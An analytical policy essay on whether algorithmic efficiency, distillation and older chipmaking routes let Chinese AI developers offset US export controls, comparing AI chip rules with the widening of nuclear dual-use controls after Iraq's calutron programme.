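If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's hardware can match the leader's present result in about 27 months. The computation needed must first fall by a factor of ten, which takes log₂10, or about 3.32, halvings.

By then the leader has the better methods too. If the smaller developer's effective compute is 1 today and the leader's is 10, better methods alone would raise them to 10 and 100 after 27 months. Leaders also keep buying processors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace the leader's hardware would grow 35-fold in 27 months, for an effective compute of about 3,500. The smaller developer would have matched the leader's old result, but the gap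 between them would have grown from 10-fold to 350-fold.

If the smaller developer's hardware also grows fivefold a year, the lag is much shorter and stays at roughly 10 months, because each developer's effective compute then grows about 14-fold a year. This is closer to what has happened so far. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The same calculation also gives seven months for a tenfold hardware gap if methods improve at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. The match is partly luck, because both the gap and the rate are very uncertain, but it suggests that Chinese developers have kept up by adding hardware as well as by using it better.

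### Three savings in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek describes its designs in unusual detail. Its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models that save computation or memory in several ways. The paper estimates that the larger model, V4-Pro, trails the best models by three to six months.

The first saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. For each token, a small routing network scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for each token. At two operations per parameter, processing a token takes about 98 billion operations instead of 3.2 trillion, or about 3% as many.

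The saving is smaller than that, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would also perform better. The fair comparison is with a smaller ordinary model of the same quality. On that basis, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), drawing on earlier studies, put the saving in training at about a factor of two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The experts also take up memory even when no token is using them, so the design needs more memory.

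Lower numerical precision reduces the memory. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes, and one stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the model has to work with heavily rounded numbers. DeepSeek applies this rounding to the experts during the last phase of training, so that the model learns to tolerate it. At 16 bits, V4-Pro's parameters would fill 3.2 terabytes, or 23 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs with 144 GB each. If all of them used 4 bits, six processors would be enough. (DeepSeek keeps some parameters at higher precision, so the true number is a little higher.)

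So far this saves memory but not time. DeepSeek notes that existing processors multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, although future hardware could be a third more efficient. Low precision helps only if the processor supports the right number format. The Ascend 910C can work directly with 8-bit integers, but not with the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek uses, which cover a wider range.

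The third saving concerns attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token it has read, the model stores a key, which determines how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new word, but the cache grows with the length of the conversation. LMCache's *DeepSeek V4 explained and why it matters to your wallet* (2026) points out that it also limits how many requests a processor can handle at once. A processor with 40 GB to spare can serve four users if each conversation needs 10 GB, or 40 users if each needs 1 GB.

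DeepSeek-V4 shrinks the cache in several steps, which the vLLM project explains together with DeepSeek's own paper:

1. The model uses the same numbers as both key and value, which halves the cache.
2. Some layers merge the entries for every four tokens into one. Each new token then consults only the merged entries that seem most relevant.
3. Other layers merge entries much more heavily, up to 128 into one, and consult all of them.
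4. The model also keeps separate entries for the most recent tokens, so it doesn't lose the detail of the nearby text.

With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% as much computation for each new token. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that the cache is about 2% of the size of one in a common older design. These figures are for very long texts, where attention accounts for most of the computation. On a short request V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion.

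DeepSeek extended the idea in September with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a smaller model that uses a revised form of the compression in 38 of its 40 layers. The company says the new model is more capable and cheaper to run. For developers who depend on Huawei, a smaller cache may help more than faster arithmetic, because Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory.

The amount of computation needed for training has become manageable as well. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the main run needed about 10²⁵ operations. A cluster like China Telecom's, with 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, could complete that run in about 100 days at the utilisation Huawei's engineers have reported for a similar type of model. This estimate leaves out breakdowns, later training and all the experiments before the main run.

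### How researchers measure the rate of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date. They attributed improvement that size and data could not explain to better methods. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimated that the computation needed for the same performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, that amounts to a roughly 22,000-fold gain.

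The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues checked this assumption and judged any difference negligible. Gundlach and colleagues disagree, based on experiments.

They first took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of these changes made little difference. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, such as better data, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at this scale.

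Then they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, which is much closer to 22,000 and comes mostly from two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

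Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. The saving nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's hardware can use the method too, but gets only about half the saving. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, someone working at 10¹⁶ operations may have gained only a factor of 20 from algorithms, less than they gained from better hardware.

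The extrapolation to 2023 is the weak point. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change the figure a great deal. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept the finding but suggest another explanation, that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up and looked for them. If so, a developer stuck at a smaller scale might find methods that suit its own situation, and past progress would be a poor guide to what it could achieve.

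An experiment from September 2026 measured the effects of data and algorithms separately. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, so here too the gains overlapped. The tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and the researchers think larger models may benefit less from carefully selected data.

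Progress also differs between tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the best scores that about 7,000 model versions reached with a given amount of pre-training computation. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. The study counted only pre-training computation, so the gains in mathematics may have come from more computation after pre-training.

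Other estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives about 3.5× a year. For running finished models, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.2× a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It uses the prices of open-weight models because anyone can host them, so competition should keep prices close to costs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least training. Its median estimate is 16× a year, and its author's preferred weighting gives 60×. Such estimates often rely on a handful of models per level.

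The last column below gives the time that a developer with fixed hardware would need to offset a tenfold gap at each rate:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to offset a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large training runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 2.3 years |
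| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models | 3.2× | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, median | 16× | 10 months |

Epoch AI's own 80% range is 2 to 50 times a year. The small-scale figures probably understate what a company like DeepSeek can gain, because its training runs are about a million times larger than those in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment. One to three years seems a fair guess for offsetting a tenfold gap if the target stays fixed.

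### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of improved compute efficiency. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can do it. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The performance effect is that developers can train a better model on any given budget, including the largest, so the level that other developers are trying to match also rises.

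The access effect matters most for a threshold goal. If a certain level of capability is enough to design a weapon or break into a network, better methods will eventually let a developer with little hardware reach it, however far ahead the leader has moved. The leader will usually get there first, which gives governments some time to prepare defences. For a quantity goal such as a commercial race, the performance effect preserves the lead.

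Pilz and colleagues list some exceptions. If a task has a performance ceiling, the leader eventually can't improve further and others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so more hardware helps little. In direct competition, such as trading, even a slight lead can bring most of the profit. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the smaller developer gets neither effect until the methods leak or someone rediscovers them.

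### Whether efficiency favours the side with less hardware

Efficiency gains can make hardware controls futile only if they help the constrained side more than the leader, however fast they come. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether they do for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

A shortage of processors gives a company good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computation, whereas a leading company has more to lose if an untested method ruins an enormous training run. DeepSeek's attention designs are a good example of what such risk-taking can produce.

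Methods also spread quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, several competitors released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company moves ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up.

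But the leaders can copy too, and DeepSeek makes this easy by publishing its designs. Any American company can build a smaller KV cache into its next model and run it on far more processors. Copying still takes time, because even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

Finding more efficient algorithms itself takes a lot of computation. Both the leading AI companies and smaller Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu spend most of their computing budget on experiments, not on final training runs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, companies with small budgets have a further disadvantage, because a method that works well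 at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. A researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has described the reverse problem, that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones.

Whitfill and colleagues go further and argue that halving the growth rate of computation would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. That seems too strong for a developer who can copy others, but it is plausible for the leaders, who have nobody to copy.

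Hardware will matter even more for discovery as AI does more of the research. In Tadepalli's model, the research labour that AI supplies equals efficiency multiplied by the physical computation available to run it. A company with ten times the hardware can therefore run ten times as many automated researchers at the same efficiency. Improving data may be a partial exception, since researchers can test many changes to a dataset with small models. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment also found the largest gains from improving data.

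Hardware becomes a limit again once a model has many users. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so serving V4-Pro's users will have taken as much computation as its main training run after about 99 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, that would take a little over three months. Using fewer active parameters would reduce the computation for training and running the model by the same proportion, so the 99 trillion figure would not change.

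Cheaper tokens also tend to increase demand for them. DeepSeek designed V4's compressed attention partly so that its models could reason for longer and do long tasks as agents. Both take far more tokens than answering a question, and reinforcement learning also takes a great many. A developer with little hardware can now train a strong model, but will have trouble offering it to as many people, or letting it work for as long, as a competitor with ten times as much hardware.

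### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer use a leader's work directly. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The technique is ordinary. DeepSeek also used it within V4, training separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding and then teaching one model to imitate them all. Distillation becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

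Distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed, but the smaller model loses more ability in some subjects than in others. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI thinks the reduction in computation can be several-fold, though probably not tenfold. This makes distillation the only method Epoch AI considered that clearly helps the smaller developer more than the leader.

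The American government believes that Chinese companies depend on distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused groups, mostly Chinese, of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", as reported in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In September the NSA and two other agencies wrote in an advisory quoted by CyberScoop that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

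Some independent evidence supports this view. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether AI models can tell who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was fairly good at recognising early versions of two Chinese model families, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, but mistook the newest ones for Claude or GPT. That fits with distillation, and Anthropic has reported large numbers of suspicious exchanges from Alibaba. But a similar style doesn't show how much ability a model gained through distillation, and a model could pick up some of the style from AI-written text on the public internet. "The core" also seems an overstatement for DeepSeek, which saves memory and arithmetic through its own designs.

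Distillation also makes effective compute harder to interpret. The student looks very efficient because the count leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation moves the student towards the teacher's level but does little to take it further. Even the White House said in its memo that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). To go beyond the teacher, a developer needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires processors. The leader can also restrict access by blocking suspicious accounts or offering its strongest models only to selected customers.

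## How export controls were widened after each route appeared

Governments have closed several of these gaps by widening their export rules, usually after buyers had already been using them for some time.

### Nuclear goods with other uses

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, governments may sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material to a non-nuclear state only if IAEA inspectors can check the material. Two groups of suppliers turned this rule into lists of goods. One, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test and published its guidelines in 1978.

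These lists left out goods with other uses. In the 1980s no country explicitly controlled the items Iraq needed for its calutrons, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. Iraqi engineers believed they could make their own vacuum pumps but found it easy enough to buy them from Germany, Switzerland and Japan without arousing suspicion. Universal Voltronics sold Iraq six power supplies, five of which kept their voltage steady enough for isotope separation. The company accepted Iraq's cover story because it was consistent with the equipment's general specifications.

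In March 1991, just after the Gulf War, the Nuclear Suppliers Group met for the first time since 1978 and began work on a list of dual-use goods. This was four months before Iraq admitted to having calutrons, so their discovery probably influenced the list but did not start it. In April 1992, 27 governments adopted the list of about 65 entries and agreed to license these goods and to refuse sales that might help a bomb programme or an uninspected nuclear plant.

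The list includes electromagnetic separators whose ion sources deliver a total of 50 milliamps or more. Each large separator at Tarmiya was designed for 600 milliamps. A machine just under the limit would need about 900 years to collect one significant quantity from natural uranium, so the limit exempts small research machines without leaving much of a loophole. The list also covers large vacuum pumps, as well as high-voltage power supplies above a certain voltage, current and stability. The suppliers later added calutron magnet poles more than two metres across to their list of specially designed nuclear equipment, but neither list covers plain iron or copper.

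Jafar's team worked at Tuwaitha in buildings that inspectors never visited, and export lists could not have revealed what it was doing there. The IAEA addressed this gap in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and any factory that makes listed equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can take samples to test for traces of uranium. The protocol binds only the states that accept it, which about 140 have done. North Korea has not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

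### From slower links to performance density

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800.

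Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 processor with the same arithmetic speed but links of only 400 GB/s, so it needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to respond. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the Bureau had learned that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the condition about links, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains, so the A800 now needed a licence.

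But a buyer could still have combined many chips that each scored just under 4,800. To prevent this, the Bureau added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's score divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern transistors counts, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding a slab of cheap, old-fashioned silicon. For data-centre chips, the restrictions start at these levels:

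| Score | Density at which restrictions start |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | No restriction |

Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,000 × 8, or 16,000. Dividing that by its die area of 814 mm² gives a density of nearly 20. If a designer split the H100 into four chips, each with a quarter of the silicon, each would score 4,000, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could connect the four to recover most of the H100's performance. But each chip's density would still be nearly 20. Any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 falls into the most restricted class, so the four small chips would be as hard to sell to China as the original.

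To avoid the rule, a designer has to spread the computing power over more silicon. A chip that scores just under 2,400 needs an area of at least 750 mm² to stay below a density of 3.2. Seven of these would match one H100 but use about six times as much silicon. Chips that score under 1,600 have no density limit, but a buyer would need 11 of them to match an H100, each with its own memory, packaging and network connection. The rule therefore still allows clusters of small chips, but they need much more hardware.

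Chips between the two classes, with a density below 5.92, can go to China if the exporter notifies the Bureau and it raises no objection within 25 days. The rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It scores about 2,370 and has a density of 2.9, but its memory is faster than the H100's. The limits applied only to arithmetic, not memory bandwidth. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, over a year after its launch, and agreed to allow sales again that summer.

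These limits apply to what foreigners sell or make for Chinese customers. By the same calculation, Huawei's Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 and has a density of 10, so TSMC could not make it for a Chinese company without a licence, but the rule does not stop SMIC from making it.

### Memory, tools and foundries

The October 2022 rule had restricted finished AI processors but not the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside them, so Chinese designers could still buy the memory. The Bureau restricted HBM on 2 December 2024, setting a bandwidth limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the stack. Officials said every type then in production exceeded this limit. A stack of HBM3, for example, provides about 800 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², or around 7 GB/s per square millimetre.

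The same package of rules covered 24 kinds of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software, and restricted trade with 140 more companies. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, it restricted software that could unlock deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for this.

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau wrote that it did not give companies longer to adjust because a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. The HBM rule gave companies only four weeks, but that was long enough for Chinese companies to build up their stockpile.

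The next rule came after it emerged in October 2024 that TSMC had been making dies for Huawei through a front company. A foundry sees a die's design but may not know who will use the die or what else will go into the package. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required foundries to presume that any logic die made at 16 nm or below is for a restricted AI processor. The rule's full name is in the Bureau's correction notice from the following month, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

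The foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The packager can check the transistor count itself, but it has to rely on the customer to say what the chip is for.

### What remains open in December 2026

The largest remaining gap is in DUV lithography. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that current controls ban sales of only the most advanced immersion machines to all of China. Sales of less advanced ones are banned only to named buyers, so other Chinese companies can still order them. The Netherlands began limiting some DUV exports in 2023 but did not widen its controls until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres say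 this gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

The main proposal for closing this gap is the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in April 2026. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. The rule can cover ASML's machines because Cymer, a California company, makes their light sources.

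*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes at least three other chip bills before Congress. They would give Congress more say over AI chip exports, require companies to track where chips are, and let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia processors in data centres abroad. The Bureau described this use of foreign data centres in October 2023, and the gap has stayed open for more than three years since.

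Support for the bills grew in November after a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the American government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. The bills could become part of the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65%, though he runs an AI safety campaign group and may be optimistic. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress against the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

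Meanwhile the administration has loosened other controls. In May 2025 it dropped a rule that would have limited AI chip sales to most of the world. It later agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 has the same logic as the H100, so it scores about 16,000, more than three times the 2023 limit and twice the Ascend 950's score.

The hybrid bonding machines that Huawei needs to stack logic also remain mostly uncontrolled. American companies need a licence to sell them to blacklisted buyers such as Huawei and SMIC, but export rules do not restrict the machines as a class. The leading makers include EV Group in Austria, BESI in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so an American rule would again need allied help. Manufacturers also use hybrid bonding for camera sensors and flash memory, which makes the machines harder to restrict without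 hurting ordinary trade. But Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI processor until around 2030, so governments have a rare chance to tighten controls before the route becomes important.

### The dispute over DUV machines and servicing

The case for tighter rules rests on SMIC's dependence on ASML. Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to control machines by what they can do, using measures such as aperture and alignment accuracy. They also want a presumption against sales to anyone in China, because a company that is not on the blacklist can buy a machine for older chips and then use it for advanced ones. Existing rules already use alignment accuracy to separate the most advanced immersion machines from the rest, so the proposal is less new than they suggest and would mostly change the threshold. They accept that China might import the parts separately, but think assembling a lithography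 machine that way would be much slower than buying one.

Servicing is the stronger part of the case, because factories can stockpile machines and spare parts more easily than they can replace ASML's engineers. CNAS argues that ending ASML's maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion machines within a year, whereas continued servicing could keep them running for up to 30 years. The one-year figure seems to depend on one expert's estimate of how often the machines need servicing by ASML, and Chinese factories are already preparing for a ban.

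The MATCH Act's 150-day waiting period gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they could import another 37 in that time, and they have known about the bill since April. Removing the waiting period would solve this, but it would also leave no time to persuade allies.

The cost would fall mainly on those allies. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025. CNAS admits that allied toolmakers would lose money while American chip and AI companies gained from weaker Chinese competition, but it calls the losses modest compared with the consequences of Chinese superiority in AI. That argument is easier for the US government to accept than for the Dutch government. The Dutch foreign ministry told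 POLITICO that such extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners".

Castro (2026) argues in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions on American chips could weaken American semiconductor companies and help their Chinese competitors, and prefers targeted enforcement. Such enforcement would help against front companies, but it alone would not stop most DUV sales, because they are legal.

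China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025. That September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and in November the two governments suspended these measures for a year. A ban on DUV sales and servicing would hurt China more than the ownership rule did, so there is a considerable risk that China would respond similarly.

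ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. CNAS replies that China has already been trying to do so for over a decade, and that keeping old machines running without ASML would occupy its few lithography engineers. Dassen is probably right about DUV, because a ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they have lacked. But if large-scale domestic production would otherwise not start until the mid-2030s, a ban could bring it forward by several years and still leave SMIC short of machines for a while. For a government that wants to slow China's chip production, a servicing ban seems worthwhile on balance if the Netherlands agrees to it, but much less clearly so if the United States imposes it on the Dutch.

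### How late the rules came

The delays look quite different depending on whether they start when someone first used the gap or when it became known:

| Gap | First used | Rule | Delay from first use | Delay once known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calutron equipment | 1982 | April 1992 | 10 years | 9 months |
| Secret work beside inspected buildings | 1986 or earlier | May 1997 | At least 11 years | 6 years |
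| AI chips with slower links | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months | 11 months |
| HBM sold separately | October 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Foundry orders through a front company | 2023 | January 2025 | 1–2 years | 3 months |
| Less advanced DUV machines | 2022 or earlier | Still mostly open | Over 4 years | Over 4 years |

Nearly all the delay in controlling calutrons came from governments not knowing that Iraq was building them, although Gsponer had seen the risk by 1980. Once governments knew, 27 of them took only nine months to agree on wider controls, partly because they had already begun work and their companies stood to lose little money.

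Most of the gaps in the chip controls were easy to see. Nvidia advertised the A800, and SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips made with DUV machines when the first American rule came out. The front company was harder to see, but the Bureau acted within three months of its exposure. The Bureau moved fastest when it could act alone and the fix cost companies little. The DUV gap has lasted longest because closing it requires the Netherlands to give up a large export business.

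Export controls cannot reach some things, however quickly governments act. The Bureau confirmed in 2023 that its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. The rule on worldwide chip sales that the administration dropped in 2025 would also have restricted the parameters of the most powerful AI models, but it exempted any that a developer had already published. DeepSeek's methods are public, like the Oak Ridge reports on calutrons, and a government cannot withdraw either. Export rules also cannot recover the machines and memory that China has already imported, or the knowledge of former ASML engineers.

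## Does the Iraqi case carry over to AI chips?

People usually compare AI chips with bomb material to justify controls. Belfield, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, sees the American chip rules as an early form of nonproliferation for the most advanced AI chips. Iraq's calutrons suggest the opposite lesson. If a state could get around nuclear controls with an old technology, perhaps AI developers can get around chip controls with old lithography and clever engineering. That conclusion needs five premises:

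1. Iraq came close to having enough material for a bomb without the controlled technology.
2. AI developers have comparable routes.
3. They can pay the penalty.
4. A small or late output is enough for their purposes.
5. Governments cannot close the routes in time.

The fourth matters most, because what counts as affordable or too late depends on how much output a developer needs.

### How close Iraq came

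Iraq never made enough material for a bomb. By January 1991 its calutrons had collected about 0.3% of a significant quantity of U-235, and Iraq probably needed another three to five years.

One reply is that the war stopped Iraq before the technology had been fairly tested. Calutrons had worked at Oak Ridge, and poor management slowed Iraq's work on them. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp names Libya and "possibly Iraq" as states held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* studies CoCom, the Western group that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It similarly finds that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies but could not absorb or spread them. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing and spreading technology, so a capable country may be able to do more by an alternative route than the Iraqi case suggests.

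Iraq's reliance on imports is a stronger objection. Iraq needed foreign iron and copper, and once the UN embargo stopped ordinary trade, it had no way to equip its second plant. The Iraqi case therefore supports the weaker premise that a state can approach its goal without the controlled item while it can still buy the uncontrolled ones.

### Matching the chip routes to the nuclear ones

Each of the four chip routes has a rough nuclear counterpart:

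| Chip route | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Older lithography | Calutrons, an older and well-documented process for the same product | Calutron uranium is as good as any other of the same grade, but SMIC's dies are only about half as dense as TSMC's |
| Chiplets | The small metal buttons from which Iraq hoped to make a bomb core in 1990 | A foundry can melt buttons together, but dies need dense wiring between them and fast memory beside them |
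| Larger clusters | The rows of separators at Tarmiya | Separators work independently, whereas processors have to wait for one another |
| Efficient algorithms | Plutonium, which does away with enrichment | Better algorithms still need processors, and competitors with more processors can copy them |

Lithography is the closest match, since Iraq and SMIC both went back to a process that the leader had already used and largely left behind. But Iraq could buy iron from six companies and power supplies from seven, while SMIC's immersion machines come almost entirely from ASML, which also makes the EUV machines that SMIC cannot have. Immersion machines are therefore a second chokepoint, controlled by the same company as the first.

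Efficient algorithms also resemble a bomb design that needs less material. The comparison may understate the AI developer's prospects, because physics sets a minimum for the material in a bomb, but nobody knows how little computation a given level of AI performance requires.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out a difference from uranium that helps governments, which is that people design chips and can build locks into them. A chip could check its location and shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country or tampered with it. Such locks could make smuggled Nvidia processors much less useful, but they wouldn't affect processors that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, because neither company has any reason to install them.

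### Who can pay the penalty

The chip routes look affordable. Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment and got about 70 grams of U-235 from its calutrons. A 5 nm-class die made without EUV probably costs between 1.5 and 6 times as much as TSMC's, and the extra electricity for a large cluster costs little. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for some years, but acknowledges that they can train on weaker domestic ones "with a cost penalty". Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, six times as many as China Telecom used for Xing 4.

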